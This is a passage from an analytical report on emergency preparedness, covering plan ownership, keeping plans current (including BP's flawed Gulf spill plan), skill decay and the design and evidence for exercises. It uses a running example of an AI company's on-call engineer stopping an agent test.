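David Walker, then head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, concluded that the president should choose "a single clearly defined, consistently communicated point person in advance" (WUNC, 2006). That would settle who commands, but it wouldn't by itself have got the supplement signed or the problems found in exercises fixed.

### Public health emergencies

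The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is legally responsible for leading the federal response to public health emergencies, so the job has an owner. Even so, in January 2022 GAO added HHS's leadership and coordination of these emergencies to its "high risk" list. GAO uses the list to alert Congress to areas that need special attention, and a listing carries no immediate penalty (Associated Press, 2022).

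GAO based the listing on more than a decade of its own reviews. Healthcare IT News' *Congressional watchdog calls HHS approach to public health emergencies 'high risk'* reports that GAO had made 115 recommendations. HHS had carried out 33, GAO had closed another ten, and 72 were outstanding, 49 of them about COVID-19. By April 2023, the total had risen to 155, with 91 not yet carried out, according to GAO's testimony *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). If the two counts are comparable, HHS and GAO resolved 21 recommendations in 15 months while GAO added 40.

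GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) examines how HHS works with other federal agencies. A statute allows HHS to make agreements to take operational control of other agencies' medical response assets in an emergency. HHS has never used this power. Its officials told GAO that national guidance was sufficient and that no agency had ever refused a request to work together. HHS did use other agreements for particular tasks, such as working with the Defense Department to buy protective equipment and tests during the pandemic.

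The officials have a point, since a department that routinely invoked its legal powers would soon have few willing partners. But an agency can agree to help and still send its teams late or to the wrong place. During Katrina, HHS was responsible for medical services while FEMA controlled the disaster medical teams, and the Senate investigators found that the two had barely coordinated where to send them. Settling control in advance is meant to prevent such failures, and the absence of refusals is weak evidence that they won't happen again.

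### The break-up of a counter-WMD office

DHS tried for some years to consolidate its work against weapons of mass destruction. In 2018 it merged two offices into the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, under an assistant secretary. The office worked mainly on detecting weapons and preparing local responders. It was the closest thing the department had to a single owner of that preparation, though it did not own a national response plan. It had just over 250 federal staff, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*.

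Having one office didn't guarantee attention to every threat. Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture* reports that Gary Rasicot, a former acting head of the office, admitted it had stopped concentrating on nuclear and radiological risks. The office's legal authority was also weak, because a senator had held up its reauthorisation in 2023.

In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was reportedly about to close DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). The assistant secretary who had led the office until that year objected in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. The office stayed open through the year, and DHS credited it with 1,020 operations, engagements, trainings and exercises in *CWMD 2025 Statistics*.

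Congress then divided its functions among seven parts of DHS, as set out in the statement accompanying the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. FEMA receives the training and exercises, the border agency receives the radiation detectors at ports of entry, and DHS headquarters receives risk assessment. The House passed the act on 30 April 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations*.

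The statement tells the Secretary to appoint a department-wide coordinator from the senior civil service and to brief Congress within 90 days on how DHS will avoid any loss of function. It does not mention any power for the coordinator to direct the seven. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, expects the work to lose influence without an assistant secretary, but thinks some of the transfers make sense, including those to FEMA and the border agency. He also wants Congress to rewrite the statute, which still provides for the old office.

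Some of the office's functions may do well on their own. FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department's science directorate, which took over the office's research, announced large investments and new posts in biosurveillance. Problems are more likely where these functions depend on each other. For example, a new detector in a subway could raise an alarm that local crews haven't trained for, even if the science directorate and FEMA had each done their own job properly.

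### Central planning and local decisions

Disaster sociologists such as Russell Dynes and Enrico Quarantelli object to central command. Neighbours and local crews usually act first, and they know things that commanders at headquarters don't. New groups form on the spot to do jobs that planners didn't foresee. On this view, effective response is improvised and dispersed, and a plan that sends every decision through one commander mostly slows down people who are already helping.

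Some evidence from the Katrina inquiries supports this. Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's air operations, told the House investigators that having two separate air-rescue commands divided the work effectively. The official route for requests, from parish to state to FEMA to the military, had largely stopped working. Honoré broke the rules by taking requests directly from the parishes, yet Lokey, whose authority he was bypassing, praised him for "doing what had to be done to get things moving".

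But dispersed rescue had problems too. Crews from different agencies saved many lives and then left people on high ground for days without food or water, because nobody had decided where to take them. The sociologists could answer that the crews needed better communication rather than a commander. That may be right, though somebody would have had to arrange the radios and drop-off points before the storm.

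The usual reply to the objection is that an organisation can own preparation centrally and still leave decisions to people on the spot. The owner makes sure responders have training, equipment, one another's contact numbers and permission to act, and then does not interfere. Mississippi came close to this. Before landfall, Carwile placed a FEMA employee in each of the three local emergency centres where he expected the worst damage, so local officials had federal help on site.

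Even the official doctrine lets each agency keep its own authority, under an arrangement called unified command. The Senate investigators relied more on that principle, while the House investigators judged the response largely by "unity of command", in which each person answers to one superior. The sociologists' argument is much stronger against unity of command than against unified command.

The reply holds only if the owner is willing to give power away. An owner who controls the budget, the exercises and the text of the plan will be tempted to require her own approval for each important step, and the engineer will have to make another phone call for each approval.

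## How plans go out of date and how they are kept current

An engineer's permission to stop a test can lapse in practice when her team is reorganized. Suppose the plan lets "the on-call engineer, Evaluations" stop a test, and in March the company merges the Evaluations team into a larger research group. Nobody has withdrawn the permission, but during an incident on a Saturday night the engineer can't find her team in the plan, so she calls an executive to ask. The plan's owner wrote it correctly and had no reason to change it unless someone told her about the merger.

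### What changes around a plan

The most common change is that people leave, so a responder who calls a number in the plan may reach a stranger or nobody. The plan owner can catch this by calling every number on the list, or by having the personnel department tell her whenever someone on it resigns or changes jobs. Nelson and colleagues say organisations should consider cybersecurity in personnel matters, including departures and job changes.

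A reorganisation can weaken a plan in a way that phoning the listed contacts won't reveal, because somebody still answers but may never have done the work. Some years before 2010, the US Coast Guard moved its oil-spill work out of its marine safety branch and grouped it with law enforcement and search and rescue. According to the Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011), written by a team of federal and state officials, this put many people with little or no experience into spill-response posts and "may have weakened" planning. The plan's owner has to check whether each new postholder has ever done the tasks the plan assigns to them, preferably before the reorganisation takes effect.

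If a plan is not updated when the law changes, responders may notify the wrong authority, miss a deadline or claim a power they no longer have. The US Justice Department's 1996 plan, for instance, predated the Department of Homeland Security. An exercise may not expose such errors if all the participants learned the old law. A lawyer who compares each new statute with the plan is more likely to find them.

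A plan may list equipment that is no longer in the warehouse, or two companies may be counting on the same boats. Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories that are updated automatically, which works well for servers. To check that boats are available, the plan's owner has to ask the supplier to deliver some on a day the supplier didn't choose.

A plan can be correct in every entry and still be of little use if the threat has changed. The UK faced COVID-19 with a 2011 strategy designed for influenza. An AI company might have written its plan when its models only answered questions, and now have a model that works unattended for days. Whoever approves a new activity should check beforehand whether the plan would work if that activity went wrong.

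Successful prevention also weakens a plan. The Coast Guard's reviewers noted that prevention had worked so well since 1990 that few of its staff had ever handled a large spill, and people had come to believe they could manage with fewer resources.

### A contact list with ten names

Suppose a list names ten people at an organisation where 20% of staff leave or change jobs each year. That rate is plausible, since US prosecutors' crisis coordinators left that role at 23% a year. If departures are independent and spread evenly over time, each person has an 80% chance of still being in post after a year. The chance that all ten are still in post is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, after a year and 0.8²·⁵, or about 57%, after three months.

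A wrong name matters less when someone else can do the job. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the ten names cover five roles, with two people for each role, either of whom can fill it.

| Time since the last check | All ten still in post | At least one person in post for every role |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 83% | 99.8% |
| Three months | 57% | 99% |
| One year | 11% | 82% |

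An owner who checks the list once a year will therefore nearly always find at least one mistake, and two on average. Ten phone calls a month would remove most of the risk. The last column is probably too optimistic, because a reorganisation or redundancies often remove a manager and her deputy at the same time.

It is better still for the plan to name roles, such as "the duty security executive", instead of people, and to point to a live directory that the company updates whenever someone changes jobs or swaps a shift. The plan then stays correct when people leave, and the authority to shut a system down passes to the new holder without an edit. The directory is also more likely to be right than the plan, since staff use it every day and quickly report mistakes.

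The incident may take the company directory offline, so responders need a recent copy on paper or on a separate system. The directory also won't give them a contact if a post is vacant, and it won't list people outside the company, such as a supplier or a university scientist. For these people, the plan should give their organisation's duty line if there is one. Otherwise, somebody has to ring their numbers regularly to check that they still work.

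### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people and started a leak that released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The oil company BP was responsible for the well. Its *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) opens with a quick guide, reporting forms and notification charts, and its pages list a custodian and a document administrator. BP had revised the plan on 30 June 2009 and was due to review it again two years later, so it was still within its review period when the explosion happened.

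The Associated Press analysed the 582-page plan after the explosion. HeraldNet's *BP's spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows* reports that the plan listed Peter Lutz, a professor who had died in 2005, as a wildlife expert. It gave wrong names and phone numbers for several other marine specialists, and out-of-service numbers for offices in Louisiana and Florida that help stranded marine mammals. Its list of sensitive wildlife included walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals, none of which live near the Gulf.

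Not all of these errors were due to age. BP first issued the plan in December 2000, so Lutz's entry may once have been right, but the mention of walruses was always wrong. Representative Edward Markey told a congressional hearing that walruses had been gone from the Gulf for 3 million years, according to a press report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). The same report said that one small Texas subcontractor had written the plans of five oil companies. Three of the five plans listed Lutz and four mentioned walruses, so checking one company's plan against another's might not have exposed the errors. Stupak (2010), in *Opening Statement*, told the hearing that the other companies were "just as unprepared" as BP.

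The government had approved BP's plan. PEER's *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from a campaign group, suggests that no regulator had seriously read it. The plan's mention of walruses is decent evidence for that, though an official who only had to confirm that it had a wildlife section could have read it and still approved it. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, only the offshore drilling regulator had to approve such plans. The regulator seldom shared them with agencies that knew more about spills or wildlife, and it never invited public comment.

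The wrong entries themselves probably did little harm. A responder who couldn't reach Lutz could have phoned another biologist, and correct phone numbers would not have shortened the leak. The oil flowed until 15 July because nobody could quickly close a well under a mile of water. IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, a copy of the commission's findings on the drilling contractors' website, describes closing the blowout preventer, the well's safety valve, as the industry's only proven option for rapid containment at that depth. PEER found nothing in BP's plan on how to cope with a deepwater blowout.

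The walrus error could have warned a reader in 2009 to ask whether anyone had checked the equipment, which was the real weakness. The National Commission concluded that the response capacity claimed in the industry's plans "did not exist", but the Coast Guard's reviewers found that BP's plan met the government's standards for response capability. Both can be right if the standards were too low, and the reviewers themselves wanted them thoroughly re-examined. The industry had moved into deep water, but its response methods had not changed. Crews in the Gulf relied on floating barriers, skimmers and chemical dispersants, as crews had in Alaska 21 years earlier after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground.

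The Coast Guard's plans for the Gulf coast were no better. After more than a decade of work, some still had sections marked "To Be Developed". They also left out the worst-case spill from an offshore well, although the region has many such wells. The reviewers judged the plans inadequate for the 2010 spill and possibly for smaller ones. These gaps are more likely to have done harm than the phone number listed for a professor who had died, because responders relied on these plans more than on any others.

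### Review dates and review triggers

If an organisation reviews its plan once a year, the next review after a randomly timed change is six months away on average. With BP's two-year interval, the average is a year. An event such as a merger of two teams can trigger a review the same day, but only if somebody tells the plan owner. A reorganisation comes with a memo but the death of an outside expert usually doesn't, so the owner needs regular reviews to catch changes that nobody announces.

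US federal requirements call for both kinds. FedRAMP vets cloud services for government use, and its *Incident Response* (last modified in May 2026) reproduces the relevant controls from NIST's security catalogue. An organisation must review its incident-response policy and procedures at a set frequency and after set events, but it chooses the frequency and the events. Designated officials must approve the plan, also at an interval the organisation chooses. The organisation has less choice about updates, because it must revise the plan to address changes in its systems or structure and problems that arise when staff use or test the plan.

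The merger of the Evaluations team would therefore require an update, but a new law or a new kind of threat would require one only if the company had put it on its own list of events. The guide by Nelson and colleagues is looser, recommending that organisations review plans periodically "or when a need for significant improvements is identified". The second condition helps only if someone notices the need. Under NIST's general framework, organisations should revise their security policy as legal requirements, threats and technology change, but Nelson and colleagues rate that element "low" for incident response.

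A plan owner would benefit from listing her own triggers and naming the person who must report each one. At the AI company, the chief lawyer could report new notification laws, and the head of research could report any model able to do something the plan doesn't cover. People forget to send such reports, so it is safer to build the trigger into an approval the company can't skip, such as the owner's signature before a new model goes into testing. Similarly, the Coast Guard's reviewers wanted government oversight of an oil company's readiness to start when the company applies for a drilling permit.

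Reviewing a plan does not help if the reviewer only changes the date on the cover. BP's staff or contractor revised its plan four years after Lutz died but left his name in it. One remedy is to record beside each contact the date somebody last spoke to them. Another is to show the plan to outsiders. A marine biologist would have quickly seen that walruses did not belong in BP's plan. The National Commission recommended that the Coast Guard and two environmental agencies review and approve the industry's spill plans, and that the public be able to comment on them.

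However, intruders could learn from a fully public plan who at an AI company can shut down which system. The controls that FedRAMP lists also require an organisation to protect its plan from unauthorised disclosure. The company could publish the plan without the phone numbers and system details, or let a few trusted outsiders read all of it.

### Staff who learned the old version

Frequent revisions to a plan can make the response worse. Suppose engineers learn in January that only an executive may stop a test. In April the plan owner gives them permission to stop it themselves, but by June half of them still haven't noticed the change. In an emergency, those engineers will wait for an executive to stop the test.

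When the Gulf oil spill happened, state and local politicians knew the system for hurricanes, in which the federal government supports the states but doesn't control operations. For oil spills, though, the federal government directs the response. According to the National Commission, the politicians' unfamiliarity with this system, and their distrust of it, led to competing state structures and attempts to take control, which made the response less efficient. Most of them had never learned the spill plan, but an engineer who remembers an outdated rule could cause similar trouble.

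The controls on FedRAMP's list deal with part of this. An organisation must tell designated staff about changes to the plan. It must also train people within a set time after they take on a role, at regular intervals from then on, and whenever changes to its systems require it. A change to the plan alone doesn't require retraining, so the company could comply by e-mailing its engineers about their new permission.

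A better approach is to separate the parts of the plan that change quickly from those that change slowly. Phone numbers, rotas and equipment lists can change daily without retraining, because responders only need to know where to find them. NIST did this with its own guidance in 2025, when it moved its links to detailed material to a website that it can update at any time. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often for a fixed publication.

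The rules about who may stop a test and what counts as an incident should change less often than the rest of the plan, because people have to remember them under pressure. Staff might do worse with rules that change every few months than with slightly flawed ones that everyone knows. The plan's owner can save small improvements for one revision a year and train people before it takes effect. If an existing rule is dangerous, the owner has to change it at once and make sure everyone on the rota knows before their next shift.

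## How training and exercises work, and what they have been shown to do

Everyone on the rota at the AI company may now know that the engineer on call can stop a test, but she still has to do it in the middle of the night. She has to find the right console, work out which running job belongs to the agent, stop it without destroying the logs, and phone the duty executive. The alarm goes off in November, ten months after she practised all of this on a course.

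### How quickly people lose skills they don't use

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled studies in which people learned a task, took a test, left the task alone for a while and took the test again. They expressed the loss as an effect size:

*d* = (average score later − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

A *d* of −1 means that the average score fell by one standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The 178 results that remained after removing outliers covered 8,719 people and had an average *d* of about −0.95.

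For gaps of more than a year, the paper reports a *d* of −1.4 in its abstract but −1.27 in its table of results. If scores follow a bell curve, −1.27 means that the average person after such a gap does worse than about 90% of people did straight after training. The paper's discussion section describes the average participant as performing at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, which sounds like a mild loss. This seems to be a slip, because a *d* of −1.4 means that the average person scores below about 92% of the freshly trained, which is a much larger loss.

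These figures are too uncertain to base a training calendar on. The estimate for intervals of more than a year comes from three results covering 275 people, and the losses don't grow steadily with time. The average *d* was −1.01 after one to seven days but only −0.65 after one to three months, presumably because different studies tested different tasks. About 88% of the results came from laboratories.

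*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. On its estimates, people who don't use a skill lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. The table extends the accuracy figure, first assuming that people lose a fixed amount each month and then assuming that they lose a fixed proportion of what is left.

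| Months since training | Accuracy gain left, fixed amount lost each month | Accuracy gain left, fixed proportion lost each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 73% |
| 6 | 54% | 53% |
| 10 | 23% | 34% |
| 12 | 8% | 28% |

By November, ten months after her course, the engineer would have between a quarter and a third of her gain left. This is a rough guide, because the analysis covers procedures with a physical component, while the hardest part of her job is judging what the alarm means. She may well do worse than the table suggests, because Arthur and colleagues found greater losses on mental tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). She also trained in a classroom on a weekday morning, whereas the alarm would reach her at home on a Saturday night. Arthur and colleagues found much greater losses when the later test took place under different conditions from the training (−2.07, compared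 with −0.94), though the first figure rests on only four results.

Researchers disagree about whether people forget fixed sequences of steps, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, faster than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues expected that they would but found the reverse. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found that people do forget fixed sequences faster. But an engineer can keep a fixed sequence on a card, so the company can save its training time for decisions that a card can't cover.

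England's health service requires hospitals to hold, at a minimum, a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. The six-month interval fits the research reasonably well. But a nurse who practises receiving mass casualties only in the live exercise could go three years without practice, and by then many of her colleagues will have changed jobs.

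### Designing an exercise

A refresher course can restore the engineer's skill, but the company needs an exercise to find out whether she, the executive and the lawyers can handle the incident together. Grance and colleagues divide the work of running an exercise into design, development, conduct and evaluation. FEMA's exercise doctrine follows a similar order, beginning with the priorities that should guide the whole programme.

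The planners first choose what to test. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies, recommends settling on one main aim early. Most of the exercises it covered had several, such as both training and assessing staff. These two aims conflict because a good trainer helps people who get stuck, but an assessor who helps them can't tell what they can do alone. One group of researchers, who had run more than 30 tabletop exercises, advised starting with problems that earlier exercises had revealed, such as confusion over roles, and then choosing a scenario. The AI company might decide to test whether staff can stop an agent outside office hours and warn the firm it has reached.

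Next they write measurable objectives. "Improve coordination between teams" is useless as an objective because any discussion between teams would seem to meet it. A better objective is that the engineer stops the test within 15 minutes of the alarm without asking permission, and that someone with authority speaks to the other firm within an hour. FEMA wants objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Requiring them to be achievable is sensible for a first exercise, but it also gives a nervous manager an excuse to set a target the team is sure to meet.

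The planners need a scenario only at this stage. It should be detailed enough to be believable, with real names and a realistic timescale, but leave some things unclear, as a real alarm would. The planners then write a timed list of injects, noting who sends each one, who receives it and what a participant should do next. For instance, at 23:55 a colleague playing the other firm's security officer rings the company's public number. The planners expect the receptionist to put the call through to the engineer, but they may discover that nobody answers that number at weekends.

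They also appoint evaluators, preferably people who didn't write the plan. Each evaluator gets a sheet listing the tasks that make up an objective, with space to record times and what people did. FEMA's rating scale has four grades, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". Chambers and colleagues add that evaluators need enough training to trace a failure to its cause. For example, if an evaluator writes "late call to other firm", the cause might be that the engineer was waiting for a lawyer to approve the wording.

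During the exercise, controllers stop play if it threatens anything real. In a tabletop exercise, if the facilitator asks "How would you handle communications?", participants can talk for an hour without deciding anything. Chambers and colleagues favour questions that force a decision at a particular moment, such as whether to close the schools now. Seating also matters because some people won't admit a mistake in front of their boss. The group that had run more than 30 exercises seated people of similar rank together and had the tables compare notes afterwards. Other researchers warned that a table of people in the same role may be unable to answer some questions.

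After an exercise, the participants hold a "hot" debrief in the same room on the same day, while they remember the details. They hold a "cold" debrief a few weeks later, when they have had time to think about what went wrong. The evaluators use both to write the after-action report.

### What each kind of exercise can reveal

A tabletop exercise can reveal that the heads of research and security each believe they decide when to stop a test. But it provides no evidence that the shutdown command works, even if everyone agrees that the engineer would use it. Grance and colleagues leave that to a separate activity they call a "test", in which staff try the actual system under conditions close to normal operation and compare the result with a measurable standard.

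Even a specialist agency can misjudge how long a technical step will take. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks, had a security incident in 2026. According to HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident*, replacing its cryptographic keys took longer than the agency expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of many partners. A tabletop exercise would probably not have revealed how long the replacement would take.

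A drill can measure how quickly the duty executive answers one call, but not what happens when the press office and a regulator ring her at the same moment. A functional exercise will show that, because one person can become overloaded while others wait. Only a full-scale exercise shows whether protective suits fit or ambulances can get through the gate, and even then, the organisers have usually fuelled the vehicles and put the best people on shift beforehand.

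A simpler exercise can be better value than an elaborate one. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, compared live exercises with cheaper simulations in which hospital staff move magnets representing patients around whiteboards against the clock. They found that the simulations offer many of the same learning benefits, including practice at triage and teamwork, with far less disruption. The comparison is difficult partly because, as Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, there has been little systematic work on whether full-scale exercises develop knowledge and skills.

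An organisation can also repeat cheap exercises, which is useful because one success proves little. A team that can stop the agent only half the time will pass a single drill half the time. If staff succeed in all of *n* independent drills, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at the conventional 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 26% after ten straight successes and 9.5% after 30. A company could easily run 30 call-out drills in a year, but nobody runs that many full-scale exercises.

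### What the studies have measured

In *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises, three-quarters of them American. Immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about plans and procedures, felt more confident, and understood their own and their partners' roles better. Organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on a real response, so the reviewers could not say whether the gains last or help in an emergency.

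The newer research is not much stronger. Chambers and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and reviewed 15 studies. Ten of these describe a single exercise, and often the people who ran it also drew the lessons. Only two of the 15 gave adequate information on every point of the reviewers' quality checklist. The review's advice on designing exercises is therefore mostly the considered opinion of experienced organisers. It is probably good advice, but nobody has shown that exercises designed this way lead to better responses.

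Educators often sort such evidence with the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels:

1. Reaction: whether participants liked the training
2. Learning: what they know or can do afterwards
3. Behaviour: whether they act differently at work
4. Results: whether the organisation does better

Most exercise studies stop at the second level, and many of them rely on participants' own ratings. Greater confidence is welcome if skill has risen too, but an engineer who gains confidence without skill may be less likely to look at the instructions or ask for help. Measuring only confidence therefore can't distinguish a useful exercise from a harmful one.

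Participants may also be poor judges of what an exercise has revealed. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps. By contrast, finding gaps was the benefit organisations mentioned most in the 2017 review. The exercises may have been too easy to expose gaps, or participants may have missed gaps that an evaluator would have seen.

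Greater Manchester offered an unusual chance to study a real response soon after exercises. In March 2017, its health services held two exercises a week apart, both using a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, most of them commanders. In Exercise Socrates, hospitals and ambulance staff dealt with 187 simulated casualties in real time. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

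Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise differed significantly from the rest on only one of 18 self-rated measures of preparation and performance. They felt better prepared by their training, with an average rating of 3.61 compared with 3.06. They rated their own performance on the day only slightly higher, at 4.06 compared with 3.94, a gap that chance could easily explain.

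Skryabina and colleagues nevertheless claim "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The survey doesn't support that, but their 21 interviews provide better evidence. One responder learned in the exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, did so on the night, and believed it saved lives. Another said the exercise had exposed a problem with blood transfusion, which staff fixed before May. The health service was still refining the casualty plan when the bomb went off, and one interviewee said officials would not have dared to use it if it hadn't worked in Exercise Socrates.

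These benefits could have reached everyone in the hospital, including staff who had never taken part in an exercise, in which case comparing individuals would miss them. This is a reasonable explanation for the survey's weak result, but people who already believe in exercises may accept it too easily. The interviewees were volunteers and may have remembered the successes best.

Of the 28 people who answered about Exercise Socrates, the more active exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of 13 for the tabletop. But Socrates had taken place less than two months before the attack, and one responder wondered whether they would have done as well six months after it. The survey also covered only health workers. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena, although Greater Manchester's emergency services had exercised for a terrorist attack the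 year before.

### Sioux City in 1989

On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 that had lost its hydraulic controls crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. Two years earlier, local services had held a live exercise at the same airport for the crash of a large airliner of a type that didn't normally land there. Emergency managers have cited the case ever since as proof that exercises save lives.

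The captain, Alfred Haynes, later named preparation and luck among the reasons so many people lived. The crew struggled with the aircraft for about 40 minutes after the engine failure, which gave the emergency services time to get into position. The crash happened in daylight and during a hospital shift change, so two sets of staff were available. Several hundred members of the Air National Guard were on duty at the airport. The pilots, helped by an off-duty instructor, also got an almost uncontrollable aircraft to the runway, which mattered more than anything the ambulance crews did.

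The exercise very likely helped, because the crews and hospitals knew one another and had already worked out how to move a large number of casualties. The number of lives this saved is hard to estimate. The exercise didn't prevent every failure, since a truck meant to resupply the fire engines with water broke down while the wreckage was burning.

### Hurricane Pam in 2004

In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge for eight days to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow-moving hurricane put much of New Orleans under more than ten feet of water, forced over a million people to leave and killed about 60,000. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and the government's response was poor even though officials had discussed a very similar storm.

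Pam was mainly a planning workshop, so the usual account of it as an exercise whose lessons everyone ignored is only partly right. Participants worked in groups, with help from a contractor, to write parts of a plan for after landfall. They didn't practise the plan because it didn't exist yet. FEMA then postponed follow-up sessions for lack of money, and by August 2005 the sections on transport and on distributing supplies were still incomplete. Pam is therefore weak evidence about whether exercises work, and better evidence that a realistic scenario doesn't by itself provide resources such as buses.

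Responders used the workshop's plans where these were definite. Boat crews took people from flooded houses to patches of high ground, and medical staff set up temporary treatment sites, broadly as agreed during Pam. The real death toll was much lower than in the scenario, partly because far more people left the city before the storm than the scenario had assumed. Better highway planning after Hurricane Ivan was a major reason so many left.

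The response might have failed even with a finished plan. The levees failed in many places, telephones and radios stopped working, and two federal officials held overlapping commands. Pam might have helped with supplies and transport, but it would not have settled who was in charge.

### A federal agency's untested plan

The third case involves no exercise. In September, CISA (2025) published an advisory about a break-in at a large, unnamed federal agency. Intruders had entered the agency's network on 11 July 2024 through a flaw made public 11 days earlier. They reached a second server on 24 July, and the agency noticed them only on 31 July. By 1 August the agency had begun to contain the intrusion, and it then asked CISA to check whether the intruders still had a way back in.

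The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. Its staff couldn't give CISA remote access to the system that collected its security logs, so at first CISA couldn't review everything it needed. CISA also wanted to install its own monitoring software, but had to wait for a board that approves changes to the agency's computers. CISA concluded that the agency could have found these obstacles in a tabletop exercise, but the agency "had not tested their plan for a long period".

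This is a persuasive example of a fault that an inexpensive tabletop exercise could have caught, but only if the scenario included outside responders and someone in the room knew how the change board worked. Senior managers exercising alone might have agreed to "call CISA" and missed the fault.

The delay also probably did less harm than the agency's other mistakes. Quicker repairs and somebody watching the alarms would have helped more than a well-rehearsed plan. The intruders were in the network for three weeks before anyone considered using the plan. On 15 July the agency's own software had raised an alarm on the first server, and nobody saw it. A web server the intruders used had no such software. When they reached the second server, the agency hadn't yet repaired its flaw, although the government's deadline for doing so hadn't passed. The advisory gives no figure for how long the missing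 procedure delayed CISA, and by then the agency had contained the intrusion.

### Plans and exercises as reassurance

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some plans "fantasy documents" and doubts that they are meant to work at all. He studied plans for huge oil spills in Alaska, for evacuating Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and for protecting American civilians in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of these disasters to know what would work. The planners made their documents plausible by comparing the unknown disaster with a familiar one. They treated flight from a nuclear attack, for example, as a larger version of an ordinary evacuation. In Clarke's view, such plans mainly serve to persuade the public and regulators that somebody has the danger under control. BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico, which mentioned walruses although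 none live there, fits this description well.

Exercises can serve the same purpose. An organisation can pick a scenario it knows it can handle, announce the date months ahead, put its best people on shift and have the plan's author write the evaluation. Everyone comes away more confident, and the organisation can report a successful exercise in its annual report. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, for instance, cited exercises of its continuity plan as evidence that it was ready for a WMD attack.

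In *Contingency planning for crisis management* (2011), Kerstin Eriksson and Allan McConnell make a milder criticism of plans than Clarke's. They argue that a plan does not guarantee a good response and is not always necessary for one. People sometimes improvise well without a plan, and a good plan can fail because leaders ignore it or the crisis takes an unexpected form. This seems right but is hard to test, because almost any outcome is compatible with it. Clarke accepts that plans can work when an organisation has enough relevant experience. His criticism applies most strongly to catastrophes, where organisations have no such experience.

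One practical answer to this criticism is to hold exercises without warning. If the duty executive knows that somebody will ring at 3 a.m. on Sunday, she can stay awake for it, and the drill doesn't show whether she would answer an unexpected call. However, a hospital can't pull surgeons out of operations for a simulated bombing, and staff who mistake a functional exercise for a real emergency may call the police. Organisations can run small drills unannounced and, for larger exercises, announce the week but not the day or the scenario.

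Planners can also write scenarios that participants may fail. They set the standard in advance, such as 15 minutes to stop the agent, and report the result even if it takes 50. An exercise that nobody could fail may be useful training, but it doesn't show whether the organisation is ready. Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, ask for rigorous evaluation with reliable performance measures because they too want exercises to identify specific gaps that an organisation can work on.

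Organisations can also use outside evaluators. In October 2023 Israel's health ministry ran a mass-casualty exercise at Yoseftal Hospital in Eilat and had independent evaluators assess it. According to *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response*, the hospital then built its training programme around the weaknesses they found. Outsiders have less reason to flatter the plan's owner, but they may not know the organisation well enough to notice when an engineer uses a shortcut that won't be available in a real incident. A mixed team would work better, with an outsider deciding whether staff met the standard and an insider explaining how they did it.

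How well exercises work depends on what happens to people who fail them. If the head of security loses her bonus over a bad result, she has a strong reason to ask for an easier scenario next year, and the planners, who may report to her, will probably give her one.

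## How exercise findings become changes, or do not

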